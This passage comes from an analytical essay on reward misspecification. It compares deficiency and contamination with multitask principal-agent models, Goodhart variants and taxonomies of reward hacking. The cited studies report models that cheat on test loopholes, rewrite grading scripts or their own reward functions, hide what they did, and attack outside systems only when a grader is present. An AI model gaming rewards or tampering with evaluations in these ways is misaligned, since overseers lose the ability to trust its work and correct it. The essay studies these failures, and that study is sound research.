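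The fall in candour comes entirely from the weight on length. A reward for accuracy alone would also omit candour but would not lower it. When candour was unrelated to length, the contamination only wasted optimization pressure. Now that candour falls as length rises, the contamination also lowers candour, and nothing in the reward offsets the loss. If length had more than three times the weight of accuracy, the loss of candour would outweigh the gain in accuracy and responses would get worse from the start.

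Candour can fall even though a long answer can be perfectly candid. Optimization makes the base policy's long answers more common, and those happen to be less candid. If the policy later learns to write long answers without bluffing, the correlation between length and candour may weaken and candour may stop falling.

### Competition for limited effort

Optimization sometimes harms what the reward leaves out because time or attention spent on one thing is not available for another. The standard economic treatment, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing. Piece rates in a factory raise similar worries,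 since workers may produce more at lower quality or neglect shared machines.

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task ($t_1$) and an unmeasured one ($t_2$), at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer pays $\alpha$ per unit of the first task. The worker also does some of the second without extra pay, as most teachers would. When a higher rate raises $t_1$ by one unit, $t_2$ changes by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$. $C_{12}$ measures how fast the cost of an extra unit of one task rises as the worker does more of the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how fast the cost of an extra unit of the second task rises as the worker does more of it. If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and paying for one reduces the other. If it is negative, they are complements, and paying for one increases both.

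Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best rate for the employer is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more work on each task. Suppose both are 1. If each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of higher-level teaching, the best rate is 0.5. If it adds half a unit instead, the best rate is 1.5, which is more than the measured task is worth by itself. And if higher-level teaching is worth 3 and the tasks are substitutes, the best rate is −0.5, so the school would do better to penalize high scores than to reward them.

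Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder to renovate a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder cares only about the total amount of attention the job takes, not how it is divided. The best contract then has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Under a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to give the job some attention and to divide it as the homeowner likes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder would put all of that attention into finishing on time.

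A language model responds less extremely to a small reward because the KL penalty discourages large departures from the base policy. But like the worker who does some good work unpaid, the base policy already shows some candour, and a reward for something else can reduce it.

The economist George Baker studied a different problem in 1992, in which the measure directs effort to the wrong places. Holmstrom and Milgrom show how to express his model in their own terms, and a simple version fits the three-feature example. Let the worker choose an amount $a_i$ of each action, with value $\sum_i w_i a_i$, measured performance $\sum_i r_i a_i$ and cost $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$. A worker paid $b$ per unit of measured performance chooses $a_i = b\,r_i$. The value minus the cost is then

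$$b\sum_i w_i r_i - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2\sum_i r_i^2.$$

With the weights $w = (0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and $r = (0.5, 0, 0.5)$, this is highest at $b = 0.6$, where it reaches 0.09. Paying for the target itself would raise it to 0.26. The ratio of the two values is 35 percent, the square of the 0.59 correlation between reward and target. Baker concluded that employers with a distorted measure should use weaker incentives than the older theory recommended, and here the best rate is indeed below 1.

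In this version, effort on one action doesn't make another harder, so accuracy and length don't draw effort away from candour, which gets none anyway. The loss comes from spending effort on length and none on candour. The result for the designers depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise the value.

A language model's limited resources are less obvious than a teacher's working hours. Under a length limit, adding caveats leaves less room for detail, and under a limit on reasoning, checking one step leaves less room to attempt another. Some qualities conflict by definition, since a response can't both commit to an answer and decline to give one, while others don't conflict at all.

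*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports an apparent competition between correctness and faithfulness, which is how well a model's written reasoning reflects the way it actually reached its answer. Training could improve either one when it was rewarded alone. When the two rewards were added together, they seemed to cancel out, and the model learned little. The cause could be the difficulty of combining two training signals rather than a limit on what a model can do. In another experiment from the same paper, training on material similar to the test improved accuracy, while one measure of faithfulness rose slightly and another fell below its starting value.

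### How far can an omitted quality fall?

Economists have long treated gaps in contracts as normal, because writing down every contingency is impossible or too expensive. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to these contracts and recommends designing AI systems on the assumption that there will always be a gap between what is rewarded and what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm such a gap can do.

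Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which the designers want more of. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and lowering any attribute frees some resources. The reward depends on only some of the attributes. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, lowering an omitted attribute would free resources for raising a rewarded one, and the reward could still go up.

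Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The limit is that their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, and assuming that each pair of attributes moves together, optimization goes as follows:

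| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete reward does a lot of good at first, when a small loss of diversity allows a gain in revenue about seven times as large. As revenue grows, the same loss of diversity allows a smaller gain. Past the midpoint, each gain in revenue is smaller than the loss of diversity, even though the reward keeps rising.

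In this example the final state is only slightly worse than the starting one, because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the total value can end below any given level, which requires two conditions. First, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, moving the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with a value of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) The second condition fails if revenue and diversity can always be traded one for one and are always worth the same, because optimization could then push diversity down forever without changing the total.

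They also identify cases in which an incomplete reward is safe. If the omitted attributes stay constant, increasing a suitably chosen reward increases value by the same amount. If the optimizer doesn't waste resources, small changes are improvements as long as the reward covers the attributes for which an extra unit of resources adds the most value. In the example, revenue and engagement meet that condition until all four attributes reach 5.

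The model's least realistic assumption, when applied to language models, is that lowering an omitted quality always helps raise a rewarded one. Cutting a caveat leaves room for more detail, but making a true statement false doesn't usually make the answer shorter or clearer. Another assumption is that optimization is complete, which developers try to prevent with a KL penalty or by stopping early. And because every attribute in the model is desirable, it covers deficiency but does not cover contamination.

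### Wang and Huang's index of distortion

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI systems and claim they can compute, before a system is deployed, how far each quality will be distorted. A developer can differentiate a reward model and ask experts or users how much each quality matters, whereas an employer can rarely see exactly how a performance measure responds to each part of a worker's effort.

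In their model, a system divides a budget of effort $B$ among $N$ qualities. Effort $e_i$ produces an amount $g_i(e_i)$ of quality $i$, with diminishing returns. The designers give quality $i$ the weight $w_i$, and the reward measures only the first $K$ qualities, with positive weights $r_i$. The system behaves as if it were maximizing $\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i)$, where

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward measures quality } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

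The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much behaviour follows the reward rather than the designers' aims. The distortion index for each quality is $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$.

Their main proposition is that the system never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an unmeasured quality, and puts in less if the ideal and actual divisions both give that quality some effort. This is correct because every unmeasured quality has an index of $1-\lambda$ and every measured one has a higher index, so effort moves from the unmeasured qualities to the measured ones.

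The computable predictions are in a corollary, which assumes that all qualities have the same production function. It says that a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. A simple example shows that this is false. Take two qualities with $w = (1, 1)$ and $g(e) = \sqrt{e}$. The reward measures only the first, with $r_1 = 0.5$, and $\lambda = 0.5$. Then

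$$D_1 = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, \qquad D_2 = 0.5.$$

With this production function, the best division of effort is in proportion to the squares of the weights. The designers' ideal is therefore 50 percent each. The system's weights are 0.75 and 0.5, so the first quality gets

$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 69\%$$

of the effort. Its index is below 1, and the corollary predicts too little effort, but it gets far too much.

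The corollary is wrong because the division of effort depends on all the weights together, not on each one separately. The weight on the first quality fell by a quarter, but the weight on the second fell by half. The cut-off in this example is about 0.64, the root mean square of the two indices, and a different set of qualities would have a different cut-off. If the reward measures only one quality, that quality always gets too much effort, however small its weight, because all the effort taken from the others goes to it.

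The corollary's further claim, that a quality with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index, can fail when the designers' weights differ. Let the first quality have $w_1 = r_1 = 1$ and the unmeasured second have $w_2 = 3$, again with $\lambda = 0.5$. The indices are 1 and 0.5, but the second quality gets 69 percent of the effort because the designers give it three times the weight. The index does correctly rank the two by how their effort compares with the ideal, since the first gets 31 percent instead of 10 and the second gets 69 percent instead of 90. A developer could still use the index for that comparison if all the qualities respond to effort in the same way.

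The index cannot measure contamination, because the model requires every $w_i$ to be positive and a feature with $w_i = 0$ would put a zero in the denominator. Wang and Huang give padding as an example of a quality with an index above 1, where the designers value conciseness and the reward favours length. But if the designers want shorter answers, length has a zero or negative weight, so the model excludes it.

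The allocation problem itself makes sense with a weight of zero. If we add length to the first example, with $w_3 = 0$ and $r_3 = 0.5$, the three features get 64, 29 and 7 percent of the effort. The unmeasured quality's share falls from 31 to 29 percent. When effort is limited, contamination reduces the effort that goes to everything else, including the qualities that the reward omits.

A quality can also receive less effort than the ideal but more than it did before training. Suppose a system starts with the ideal division of one unit of effort, half a unit for each quality. If training doubles its total effort, perhaps by teaching it to reason for longer, and the unmeasured quality gets 31 percent of the new total, that quality receives 0.62 units. It improves, though by less than it could have. Wang and Huang mention that effort on a measured quality can also help an unmeasured one. For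 example, careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence. They argue that this reduces the shortfall without eliminating it.

They also predict that the problem will get worse as AI systems use more tools. Each tool can be used well or badly, as can each pair of tools that work together, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, 20 tools involve at least 115 qualities and 100 tools at least 2,575. Developers who can check five qualities per tool would cover at most 87 percent of the qualities with 20 tools and at most 19 percent with 100.

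This count treats all qualities as equally important, and they probably aren't. The argument also depends on how we count the qualities a reward covers. In reply to the suggestion of a single overall judgement, Wang and Huang argue that one score provides only one dimension of feedback. But the reward in their own model is a single weighted sum that covers $K$ qualities. A reward identical to the target would also be a single number, and it would leave nothing out. The practical difficulty is getting a judge to notice everything that matters, and the number of scores it returns doesn't determine whether it does.

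### Effects on behaviour that nobody scored

Correlation and competition concern the responses that the reward scored. Training can also change how a model behaves in situations unlike those in training. The evidence for this comes mainly from models that learned to exploit flawed rewards.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit the rewards in its own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the result with open models from two families. They trained the models on programming problems whose tests had loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. Some models were given instructions that described the loopholes but told them not to exploit them. Others had learned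 about the loopholes earlier, from invented documents. For comparison, the researchers gave models the same training with the loopholes closed.

Most of the models learned to cheat. Misbehaviour was more common than in the models that had no loopholes to exploit on some tests, chiefly those that let the model interfere with monitoring or blame a colleague. On other tests it hardly changed, and one large model misbehaved less often after one version of the training. Two of the four models had already become worse after reading the invented documents, before any reward was involved, so the rewards can't account for all of the misbehaviour.

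OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports a limited effect. One of its models was GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic programming answers that cheated on tests. None of the models that learned to cheat gave any misaligned answers on the main misalignment test, but they were more deceptive on narrower tests.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated tests that offered a score, the model took seriously harmful actions, including attacking outside systems to find the answers, but it appeared aligned in tests without an obvious grader. The model they started from never made such attacks, which suggests that the training caused them.

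OpenAI offers an explanation that fits the split between the two kinds of test. A model may learn to work out what its grader rewards and act accordingly, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. During training this can look the same as doing the task properly, because both earn the reward. The two differ when the grader would reward something the designers do not want. OpenAI reports that training versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

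If this is what happened, training sharply reduced the model's honesty and restraint only where there was a reward to pursue, so an average over ordinary tests would have shown little change. Qi and colleagues say that the model is very hard to identify as misaligned from normal behavioural tests.

Cheating earned a reward in these experiments because the tests were deficient and did not check whether the model had done the task as intended. That deficiency does not explain why cheating on programming problems should affect behaviour elsewhere. The wider effect depends on what the model learned from being rewarded, and the same omission had quite different effects in different models. The researchers also chose or built environments with known loopholes, so the results do not show how much an ordinary training run would change a model.

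### Unrewarded qualities that improved

Learning to satisfy a reward can also improve things the reward doesn't measure. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, using several automatic rewards of different quality. A larger model judged the results.

In one experiment, a small model answered questions about charts, and the reward depended only on the format of its answers. The reward rose by a factor of 4.7 and accuracy by a factor of 1.1. Accuracy therefore improved slightly even though the reward omitted it, but a tidier format may just have made correct answers easier to recognize. The judge's overall rating of the answers fell, so training against this reward had raised one omitted quality and lowered others. With rewards that also checked the answer, accuracy rose at least four times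 as much for each unit of reward.

Most of the other experiments used requests that a model should either answer or refuse, depending on the image. One reward checked only whether the model refused. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless one earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. If a model thinks a request is risky with probability $p$, refusing has the higher expected reward when

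$$6p > 3(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is above one third. An answer to a harmless request earned the same 1.5 points whether it was useful or nonsense, and a small penalty for each word favoured short ones.

After training with this reward, the judge's average rating of responses fell by 0.98 points on a ten-point scale for the smallest model and by 0.64 points for the largest. Yao and colleagues then reduced the points for refusing or answering and added credit for words shared with a reference answer. The new reward did not depend on the image, but the average rating rose at all four model sizes, by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points from smallest to largest.

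The judge's criteria included helpfulness, understanding of the image and attention to the specific question, none of which the reward measured directly. A response that shares many words with a good answer probably has more of these qualities, so the correlation route works in the designers' favour here. This explanation is tentative because Yao and colleagues did not report ratings for each criterion, and the judge also saw the reference answer. The averages also don't show that between 26 and 42 percent of responses got worse, depending on model size.

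Yao and colleagues next tried to include the image in the reward by giving credit for words that named things in it. The share of responses that the judge classed as exploiting the reward rose at every model size, from 25.5 to 27.7 percent for the smallest model. A response could earn this credit by listing objects without using them to answer the question, so correcting an omission had introduced contamination. In the chart task, where a language model checked whether the answer fitted the image, the share fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, which is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks.

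Among the qualities that rewards leave out, faithful reasoning has the most varied record. A reward for correct answers alone does not depend on whether the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work in which faithfulness improved at first under such a reward, then levelled off well short of the maximum. In *Why2Speak* (2026), rewarding accuracy left faithfulness about the same as in the base model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that accuracy could rise without the reasoning becoming more faithful. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites work in which further training weakened the link between a model's reasoning and its answer.

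Part of the disagreement probably comes from how faithfulness is measured. Researchers can plant a hint in the question and see whether a model that uses it admits to doing so, or they can alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Chance also plays a part. *Why2Speak* repeated the accuracy training three times, and the results varied more between those runs than between different rewards.

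The early improvement and later plateau would make sense if accuracy depended on faithful reasoning at first. A model that can't yet solve a problem in one step has to write out useful work and rely on it, so rewarding correct answers also encourages reasoning that actually leads to the answer. Once the model can reach the answer without the written steps, the reward no longer encourages it to keep them faithful.

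## Do the labels predict more than other classifications of reward failure?

Training with rewards that omit faithful reasoning has sometimes made reasoning more faithful, sometimes made it less faithful, and sometimes had no effect. A developer who knows only that a reward is deficient therefore can't predict how training will affect the quality it omits. Machine-learning researchers have classified reward failures in several other ways, some of which might predict this better.

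### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt distinguish three mistakes in reward design. Their main example is a city that wants to shorten commutes and reduce hard acceleration, which causes carbon emissions. If the penalty for acceleration is too small, the mistake is a misweighting. If the reward uses average speed in place of commuting time, it is an ontological error, because a different quantity stands for the same idea. If the city measures speed only on highways, and so pushes congestion onto local streets, it is an error of scope.

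They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. They then trained policies of very different sizes and recorded whether the true reward fell as the policies got larger. The policies were small networks for control tasks, not language models. The table adds the closest of Brogden and Taylor's four faults to each reward:

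| Faulty reward | Type of mistake | Closest label | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: small penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | Distortion | No |
| Traffic: small penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Distortion | Abruptly |
| Pandemic: small penalty for harm to health | Misweighting | Distortion | No |
| Atari: small weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | Distortion | No |
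| Traffic: average speed for commuting time | Ontological | Scale unit bias | Abruptly |
| Pandemic: no political cost | Ontological | Deficiency | Abruptly |
| Atari: penalty for shooting | Ontological | Contamination | No |
| Diabetes: health risk for cost | Ontological | Deficiency | Gradually |
| Traffic: speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Deficiency | Abruptly |

The abrupt drops happened when larger policies switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, small policies learned to merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger policies stopped on the ramp instead. In an invented example, 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second after a merge. If one car stops on the ramp instead and the other 19 speed up to 22, the average speed rises to 20.9, but the stopped car never arrives. Anyone who extrapolated from the small policies, or measured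 covariances on a policy that always merged, would have missed this failure.

Larger policies don't always do worse, as Gao and colleagues' results with a larger language model showed.

### Where the two classifications disagree

Misweighting is distortion, and an error of scope is a kind of deficiency. Ontological errors have no single counterpart. One of them, ignoring political cost, is a plain omission. In the diabetes simulation, the true reward is the patient's total cost, and the proxy, a measure of health risk, omits the price of insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. The larger policies lowered the risk but cost more overall.

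Using average speed as a reward is an example of scale unit bias. A car's travel time is the distance divided by its speed, so the reward contains the right information about each car, but on the wrong scale. A car that speeds up from 0 to 2 metres per second raises the average as much as one that speeds up from 20 to 22, though the first change matters far more to the person in the car.

The shooting penalty is an awkward case too. The game awards points for destroying enemies, so the penalty has the wrong sign and, strictly read, is distortion. But it did no harm, because the larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints.

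All three deficient rewards lowered the true reward, compared with two of the other six. This is only weak evidence that the label predicts failure. If the five failures had been spread at random over the nine rewards, all three deficient ones would have failed about 12 percent of the time. Anyone who relabels the rewards now also knows the results, which could influence the labels. The reward with the scope error used speed as well, so its failure may have had more to do with the scale than with the omission.

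The amount of optimization mattered as much as the type of mistake. With the misweighted Atari reward, using larger policies did not lower the true reward, but in a separate test with longer training, the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, giving the policy finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the faulty reward stayed about the same.

Pan and colleagues also measured how well each faulty reward correlated with the true one. The pairs with very high correlations showed no failure, and those with negative correlations showed the worst failures. Correlation is probably a better guide than any of the labels, but some rewards failed despite a clearly positive correlation. Calculating the correlation also requires the true reward, which developers of language models don't have.

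### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies failures by how optimization breaks the link between a measure and a goal. The regressional form occurs whenever a measure is the goal plus some noise, because selecting high scores also selects noise that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, a relationship that held under ordinary conditions fails at the extremes, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument was built to measure.

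In the causal form, someone intervenes on the measure rather than selecting by it. For example, a teacher who raises the grades in the register does not increase anyone's learning. In the adversarial form, someone with other goals exploits the measure. The usual story is that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed".

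These forms of Goodhart's law don't correspond to deficiency and contamination, because a single fault can take several of them. Suppose the contaminating feature is length, which has a correlation of 0.7 with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. If a developer selects answers one standard deviation longer than average, they will be 0.7 standard deviations better on average. If the policy instead learns to pad its answers by the same amount, they won't be any better. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart, and expect it to look much like the regressional form in their experiments. If the padding continues until readers lose patience, the failure is extremal.

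The form of failure predicts the effect of further optimization better than the label does. Under the regressional form, performance on the goal improves by less than the score suggests, and a developer who knows how noisy the measure is can correct the estimate. Under the extremal form, performance on the goal may start to get worse. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. But a developer can't usually tell in advance which form will occur, because it depends on responses the policy hasn't yet produced.

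Manheim and Garrabrant do describe something very like the psychologists' pair, which they call an "ignored additional cause". Either the measure depends on something unrelated to the goal, or the goal depends on something the measure misses. They group the two together, since both weaken the correlation. But the two cases lead to different forecasts. Let $X$ be the additional cause:

$$\text{contaminated: } R = U + X, \qquad \text{deficient: } U = R + X.$$

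Suppose that in each equation the two terms on the right are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. A response with a reward of 2 then has an expected target value of 1 if the reward is contaminated, because on average half of the reward comes from $X$, and 2 if the reward is deficient. With a deficient reward, the designers miss whatever they could have gained by also selecting for $X$, but the reward doesn't overstate the target on average.

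The label also matters when $X$ has heavy tails. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the contaminated case, where the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. In the deficient case, the tail of $X$ is harmless because nothing selects for or against $X$.

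So the label predicts something here, but only if $X$ is independent of everything else. An omitted quality often isn't independent, for the reasons given in the previous section. If $X$ falls by 0.6 units for each unit of reward, the expected target at a reward of 2 is 0.8, which is lower than in the contaminated case.

### Classifying by what the policy exploits

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort failures by the part of the system that a policy exploits. At the feature level, the policy produces surface traits that raise the score, such as padding or agreement. At the representation level, it skips work that the evaluator can't see, for instance by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it manipulates the judge, perhaps with text telling a language model to approve. At the environment level, it interferes with the tests, logs or tools that the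 evaluation depends on.

The feature level largely corresponds to contamination and the representation level to deficiency. Wang and colleagues illustrate the representation level with a valid proof and a fabricated one that get the same score. The evaluator and environment levels also cover whether the policy can influence the scoring itself, which the psychologists' two labels do not.

Wang and colleagues also predict that exploitation moves up through these levels as policies become more capable. The evidence for a fixed order is mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini could edit both its program and the test files. The model learned to rewrite grading scripts early on, and learned to obscure what it was doing only later, under more optimization pressure. This suggests that access matters as well as capability. Quan and colleagues use a similar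 list of categories and say explicitly that it is not a scale of severity.

Classifying by target may be more useful for predicting how easily a monitor will detect a failure. Quan and colleagues' four stronger detectors with complete results correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of the cases where a model might have overwritten its own scoring code. They correctly classified only 54 to 72 percent of the cases of interference with the surrounding system, such as changing a timeout. There were at most 43 interference cases, and the categories came from different sources, so the gap may be partly due to the data.

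In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They separate systems that game a training signal from those that break the intended constraints of their environment, and acknowledge that these categories overlap. For example, their robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things under the table could go in either category. One could say that the reward omits where things belong, or that the designers forgot to forbid using the space under the table.

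### Tampering with the scorer

Deficiency and contamination fit tampering badly because both labels describe the weights in a fixed scoring rule, and a policy that tampers can change the rule itself. Quan and colleagues give the example of a model that is supposed to solve a number puzzle and instead replaces the function that checks its answer with one that always passes. This could be called contamination, because the reward responds to an irrelevant edit, or deficiency, because nothing checks that the function is intact, even though the original checker may have been perfect.

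The evidence on how often reward tampering happens comes mostly from artificial conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. They did this in less than 1 percent of cases, and further training against gaming did not eliminate it. According to the review, the experiment doesn't show how often tampering would arise without such a curriculum.

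Reinforcement learning may make exploits in general more common. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning. On a benchmark cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. These figures cover several kinds of exploit, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against pooling different mechanisms into one rate.

*Countdown-Code* reports that behaviour learned before reinforcement learning can lead to severe reward hacking, even in otherwise weak models. The covariance rule would predict this, since optimization can amplify tampering that the policy already does occasionally.

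### Forecasts for five failures

The table compares what one could forecast for five failures from the label alone with what one could forecast from covariance or competition for effort:

| Failure | Label | Forecast from the label alone | Forecast from covariance or competition | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Contamination, if detail counts separately | Padding earns reward | Answers grow if longer answers to the same prompt score higher | Answers grew on all three of Singhal's data sets |
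| Sycophancy | Contamination, often with poor measurement of truth | Agreement earns reward | Agreement rises where its reward gap is positive and falls where it is negative | Best-of-N produced both changes |
| Confident guessing | Deficiency | Nothing discourages guessing | Guessing spreads, because lucky guesses earn reward and admissions of ignorance don't | Rates vary widely between leading models; rewarding abstention cut wrong answers |
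| Unchecked errors | Deficiency | Errors go unpunished | Persuasive errors spread if persuasion earns reward or displaces checking | Correctness barely changed, and raters approved more wrong outputs |
| Tampering | Neither fits well | None | Little change if the policy never tampers; growth once it sometimes does | Under 1 percent of cases after a curriculum of gameable tasks |

These explanations all fit known results, but none predicted them in advance. Researchers had already found the failures in the table, so people filling in the fourth column know which result they have to explain. The explanations are also flexible. If answers had become shorter, someone could have looked for a negative covariance and probably found one.

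The sycophancy row comes closest to a real test, because Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gaps before they ran best-of-N. The label "contaminated by agreement" could not have predicted their result, because it gives the same answer for every prompt, while the same reward model scored agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others.

The label is somewhat more useful for deciding what to measure. Someone has to suspect that agreement is earning unwarranted reward before they can calculate its reward gap.

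### Forecasting from gaps in the evaluation

Wang and Huang meant their index to predict failures before they are observed, but they too illustrate it with sycophancy and length bias, which were already well known. They leave controlled tests to future work, but they propose one that their prediction could fail, which is to give the same model more tools and see whether the qualities that nobody evaluates get worse.

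*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a simplified version of their index that uses deficiency directly as a forecast. The user lists the qualities that matter and tags each item in an evaluation with the qualities it tests. If $C(d)$ is the effective coverage of quality $d$, the distortion is

$$D(d) = 1 - \frac{C(d)}{\max_{d'} C(d')}.$$

If clarity has a coverage of 10, accuracy 5 and honesty 0, their distortions are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the library flags honesty as the quality most at risk.

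This is a useful way to find gaps if the user thought to list honesty, but it has some odd properties as a forecast. Coverage is relative to the best-covered quality, so an evaluation with one item for each quality gets the same perfect result as one with a hundred items for each. A second function adjusts for the number of tools a system uses, $T$, by multiplying the distortion by $\log_2(2^T/(T+1)+1)$ and capping the result at 1. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so every quality with a distortion above about 0.15 gets the maximum, and the index can no longer rank those qualities. The index also cannot represent an uncovered quality improving along with a covered one.

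### Validity that decays in use

These classifications all describe how a measure fails. Psychologists also ask how well a measure holds up in use. Gottfredson lists susceptibility to compromise as a standard separate from validity and reliability. It is how easily use can damage either one. Two measures can start out equally accurate but differ greatly in how easily use damages them.

The damage can come from scorers, who may grow careless or lenient, or from the people being scored, who may learn the questions in advance. Gottfredson compares a written test, which hundreds of people can take at once, with a practical test given to one person at a time. Testing everyone this way may take weeks, so those who have taken the practical test can talk to those who haven't. The risk is greatest when scores affect pay or promotion, and she uses this to explain why Bartlett's research and appraisal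 scores sometimes failed to correlate.

Gehrmann cites several studies in which the reported performance of reward models did not correlate with the performance of the policies trained on them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise notes that a reward model can predict preferences accurately on familiar data without producing a well-behaved policy.

Two examples from earlier sections show that this property is separate from the labels. Length contaminates the reward in both. In the three-feature example, where the features are normally distributed, optimization changes the averages but not the correlations, so the reward correlates 0.59 with the target at any optimization pressure. In the example where half the answers are correct and length follows an exponential distribution, the correlation between reward and correctness falls from 0.71 before optimization to 0.41 at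 $\beta = 1$ and 0.07 at $\beta = 1.8$.

One could conclude that susceptibility to compromise predicts reward failure and that the labels only describe it. Susceptibility would explain why the misweighted Atari reward was harmless until the policy trained for longer. It also covers tampering, where a checker may have no fault until the policy edits it. People can partly judge susceptibility in advance, as Gottfredson does when she compares written and practical tests. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats "non-corruptibility" as a separate requirement for any metric and suggests "pre-gaming", an exercise in which designers imagine how people would cheat before adopting a metric.

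This view can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a reward was susceptible is that its validity fell, then calling it susceptible only restates the result. Gottfredson writes that susceptibility is "not entirely an inherent feature" of a measure, because it also depends on how an organization uses and maintains the measure. For a reward model, it depends on the policy, the optimization pressure and the responses that the policy can produce, which are the same things one needs to know to calculate a covariance. A developer who learns that a reward's validity will fall also still has to find out whether the policy will pad, flatter or bluff, and the labels at least suggest where to look.

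For most failures, then, susceptibility to compromise is better treated as something to predict than as a predictor. Wang and Huang conjecture that it increases once a system passes some level of capability. Below that level, they suggest, a system puts all its effort into the task and the things its evaluators measure. Above it, the system benefits from spending some effort on making its work harder to evaluate, so a more capable system could serve its designers worse. They have not proved that such a threshold exists, and their argument assumes that evaluators cover no more of what matters as systems become more capable. Wen and colleagues found that a policy trained against hurried human raters can produce tangled programs that are harder to evaluate, but this does not establish a threshold.

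Tampering is the main exception, because a developer can observe the cause of the weakness before training starts. One of Manheim's questions about a metric is who can change the data behind it. For a program that scores a model's code, file permissions determine the answer. If the model can write to the file that contains the tests, it can tamper with the reward, even if the reward is neither deficient nor contaminated and no model has yet exploited the weakness.

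## Do deficiency and contamination need different repairs?

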